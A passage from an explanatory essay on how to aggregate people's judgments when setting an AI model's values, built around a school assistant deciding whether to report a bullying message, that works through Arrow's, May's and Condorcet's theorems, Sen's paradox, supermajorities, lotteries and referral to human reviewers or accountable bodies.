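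The school can vote on each reason and let the results decide, in which case the assistant reports the message. Or it can vote only on whether to report, in which case the assistant stays silent. If the reasons are matters of fact and people's errors are independent, voting on the reasons is usually more accurate. Suppose *p* and *q* are both true, and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly. About 96% of the time, *p* and *q* will each win a majority. But each person has only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of accepting both, so a direct vote will almost always go against reporting.

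If people disagree over values, the case for the direct vote is stronger. Two of the three people think the assistant should not report the message, and they could reasonably object to a procedure that has the assistant report it in the name of the majority.

The conflict can become much worse when there are more reasons. If three people each reject a different one of three conditions, every condition passes by two to one, but nobody thinks all three hold. A list of rules for an assistant can have the same problem. If each member of the public rejects ten of 95 principles, and these rejections are spread evenly across the list, every principle has 89% support. That would be enough for inclusion in the public constitution that Huang and colleagues compiled, yet nobody accepts the whole list. Organisers can check for this by asking people to approve the finished document as well as its parts.

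A unanimous vote on the conclusion can also mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majorities can also contradict themselves when people rank policies. Suppose one person ranks three policies X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the group votes on X and Y first and then compares the winner with Z, it chooses Z. If it starts with Y and Z and then compares the winner with X, it chooses X. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome.

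The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings could avoid such trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the standard version of his result uses five conditions:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
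4. There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Voting on each pair can break the second, as in the example of X, Y and Z. A Borda count breaks the fifth, so adding a badly written reply could change which of two other replies ranks higher.

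The theorem doesn't imply that a contradiction will arise in every case. The school's four policies can be ordered from the most reporting to the least. If everyone has a favourite point on that line and likes policies less the further they are from it, and the number of voters is odd, majority votes can't form a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. A school can therefore use majority votes without risking a cycle when a disagreement is about how much of something to do. In this case, though, the median voter is in the larger group and wants A, so the result is consistent but still gives the smaller group nothing.

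Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. People could grade each policy "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the school could adopt the policy with the highest median grade. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem doesn't cover grades. But grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. The theorem also doesn't apply to the sum and maximin, but only because they compare one person's scores with another's. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one policy to another isn't enough to avoid the theorem unless those strengths can be compared between people.

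When people rank three or more options, the rankings alone may not determine a single answer, so someone who claims that the public chose a policy should also say which rule produced that choice. Some political scientists have taken the theorem to show that "the will of the people" is an illusion, but the more modest conclusion seems better supported.

### The best case for majorities

Arrow's problem disappears when there are only two options. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is then the only rule that works for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes in the votes. The last requirement means that a voter who switches to an option can never hurt it and can break a tie in its favour.

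Majority rule also satisfies the most people, which makes it a good choice when everyone has about the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake gives the highest total benefit. In the choice between policies A and B, the 55% who prefer A have 1 point each at stake, and the 45% who prefer B have 2. The weighted votes are therefore 0.55 for A and 0.90 for B, so the weighted vote selects B even though the majority prefers A.

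The strongest argument for following the majority applies when there is a right answer. In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if 101 annotators were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

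Stopping people from talking to each other is not enough to make their judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking.

Suppose three quarters of questions are straightforward and each person has a 70% chance of answering them correctly. The rest are misleading, and each person has only a 30% chance. People are still right 60% of the time overall, but they tend to go wrong on the same questions.

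| Size of group | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

A large group gets nearly every straightforward question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy can't rise above 75%. With a panel of three, the usual size in moral datasets, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. A developer who tested small panels and assumed that larger ones would keep improving could badly overestimate their accuracy.

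Shared errors also make a big majority much weaker evidence. With independent errors, the odds that the majority was right in the 70–30 split over the teacher were about 11 million to one. If people share errors as in the table, the odds are only three to one, because a misleading question would produce that majority just as easily. People with different backgrounds and sources of information may share fewer errors, so a more varied panel can be more useful than a larger one.

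The argument also assumes that a moral question has a correct answer, which many philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument doesn't require moral facts independent of human beings. A standard that a society has constructed is enough, as long as it exists before the vote and doesn't depend on the result. A vote on whether a message breaks the school's existing rules can meet this requirement, but a vote on what the rules should be may not.

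### Leaving the choice to individuals

Some disagreements don't need a group decision. If one person wants blunt answers from an assistant and another wants gentle ones, each can have what they want. The economist Amartya Sen argued that everyone should have a personal sphere in which their own preference decides the outcome, however many people disagree.

Sen also proved that even a very small personal sphere can conflict with what everyone wants. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have access to a single copy of a controversial novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. If each decides whether he himself reads the book, Prude won't and Lewd will. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd.

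The conflict arises because Lewd and Prude each care about what the other reads. One response is to give such preferences no weight, so that a majority's dislike of what someone reads in private wouldn't count. Another is to let people trade their rights, though Lewd could then bargain over what Prude reads.

Individual choice suits questions where the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, such as an assistant's tone or whether to receive religious advice about one's own life. It doesn't suit the school's decision, since a report affects the person accused as well as the person who wants to send it. Individual choice also works only if people know they have it. If nearly everyone keeps the default setting, whoever picks the default makes most of the choices.

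### Requiring more than a majority

A school could require 60% support before it changes its policy. None of the four policies has 60% support against any of the others, so whichever one is already in force would stay. A supermajority rule therefore still chooses between the groups, because it leaves the decision to whoever set the existing policy.

This breaks May's requirement to treat both options alike, but there can be good reasons to favour one of them. Criminal courts presume innocence because they regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. Developers might likewise require strong support before the assistant does something irreversible, such as reporting a person to the police.

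The protection can also block justified reports. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a particular report is justified, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. Under majority rule, they approve about 2% of unjustified reports and 98% of justified ones. If the school requires two-thirds support, they approve almost no unjustified reports, but only about 8% of justified ones. Such a rule makes sense if a wrongful report is far worse than a missed one, but it is a poor way to be cautious if silence would badly harm the victim of the bullying.

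Supermajority requirements suit decisions where doing nothing is reasonably safe and action is hard to undo. They also suit changes to basic protections, because they stop a narrow majority from removing a minority's rights. But they protect unfair arrangements as effectively as fair ones, so someone first has to decide whether the existing rule deserves protection.

### Drawing lots

Drawing one ballot at random removes the incentive to misreport, but it does badly in the school's case. The larger group can expect an average score of 7.75 and the smaller group 2.25. Tossing a coin between B and C would raise these to 8 and 3, but the random ballot can never choose B or C because neither is anyone's favourite.

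Lotteries are better when people have equal claims to something they can't share, as some pairs of kidney patients do. They can also be fair for small decisions that come up often, because luck tends to even out. But they are a bad way to settle what counts as bullying. Two students who sent similar messages would have good reason to complain if the assistant reported only one of them because of a lottery.

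### Referring the case to a person

A system can send a case to someone who can investigate instead of deciding it itself. Policy C sends the case to the complaints officer, who can ask whether two students were joking or whether anyone has already dealt with the problem. This is most useful when a case depends on a missing fact.

Referral costs time, so a system can't refer everything. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*, a human reviewer is right with probability *h*, and a mistake is *L* times as costly as a review. Referring the case is worthwhile when

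(*h* − *p*) × *L* > 1.

If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, and a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the left side is 2.5 and the system should refer the case. If a mistake costs 10 times as much, the left side is 0.5 and the system should decide by itself. Referring cases to a hurried reviewer who usually accepts the system's suggestion adds cost but little accuracy.

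The formula doesn't apply to disagreements over values, where there may be no agreed way to say who is right. A human reviewer can still be useful because they can hear objections, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. But the reviewer's values then replace the crowd's, and the school should choose reviewers with that in mind.

Abstaining also has consequences while the decision is pending. If the complaints officer is away for two weeks, the assistant's policy is in effect D until the officer returns. A self-driving car with failed brakes can't wait at all. Systems that face urgent decisions therefore need a rule in advance. Referral suits cases where delay does little harm and someone competent is available.

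### Deferring to law or an accountable body

If the law already specifies who must report bullying and what must stay confidential, the school's assistant should normally follow it, whatever the survey found. People then know what to expect, and those who think the law is wrong can campaign to change it or challenge it in court, neither of which is possible with an average of anonymous labels.

Where the law leaves room for choice, a school board could decide. It could hear from the accused as well as victims, publish its reasons, and consider policies that weren't in the survey. For example, it might adopt C for a year, require the complaints officer to answer within two days, and then review how many reports were mistaken. An aggregation rule can't produce any of this, because it can only select from the options people scored.

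This approach suits decisions that bind people who disagree, especially those that restrict someone's rights or expose them to punishment. It also suits limits that should not change with each new vote, such as the German commission's ban on considering age in crashes.

Laws and official bodies can be wrong, however. Slavery was once legal, and a law written before a technology existed may give no useful guidance on it. An assistant used in many countries also faces conflicting laws. If a board's members disagree, they still need a voting rule, with all its problems. And a body is accountable only if the people it affects have a real way to appeal its decisions and replace the decision-makers. A company that appoints its own advisory panel and can ignore its advice gives them neither.
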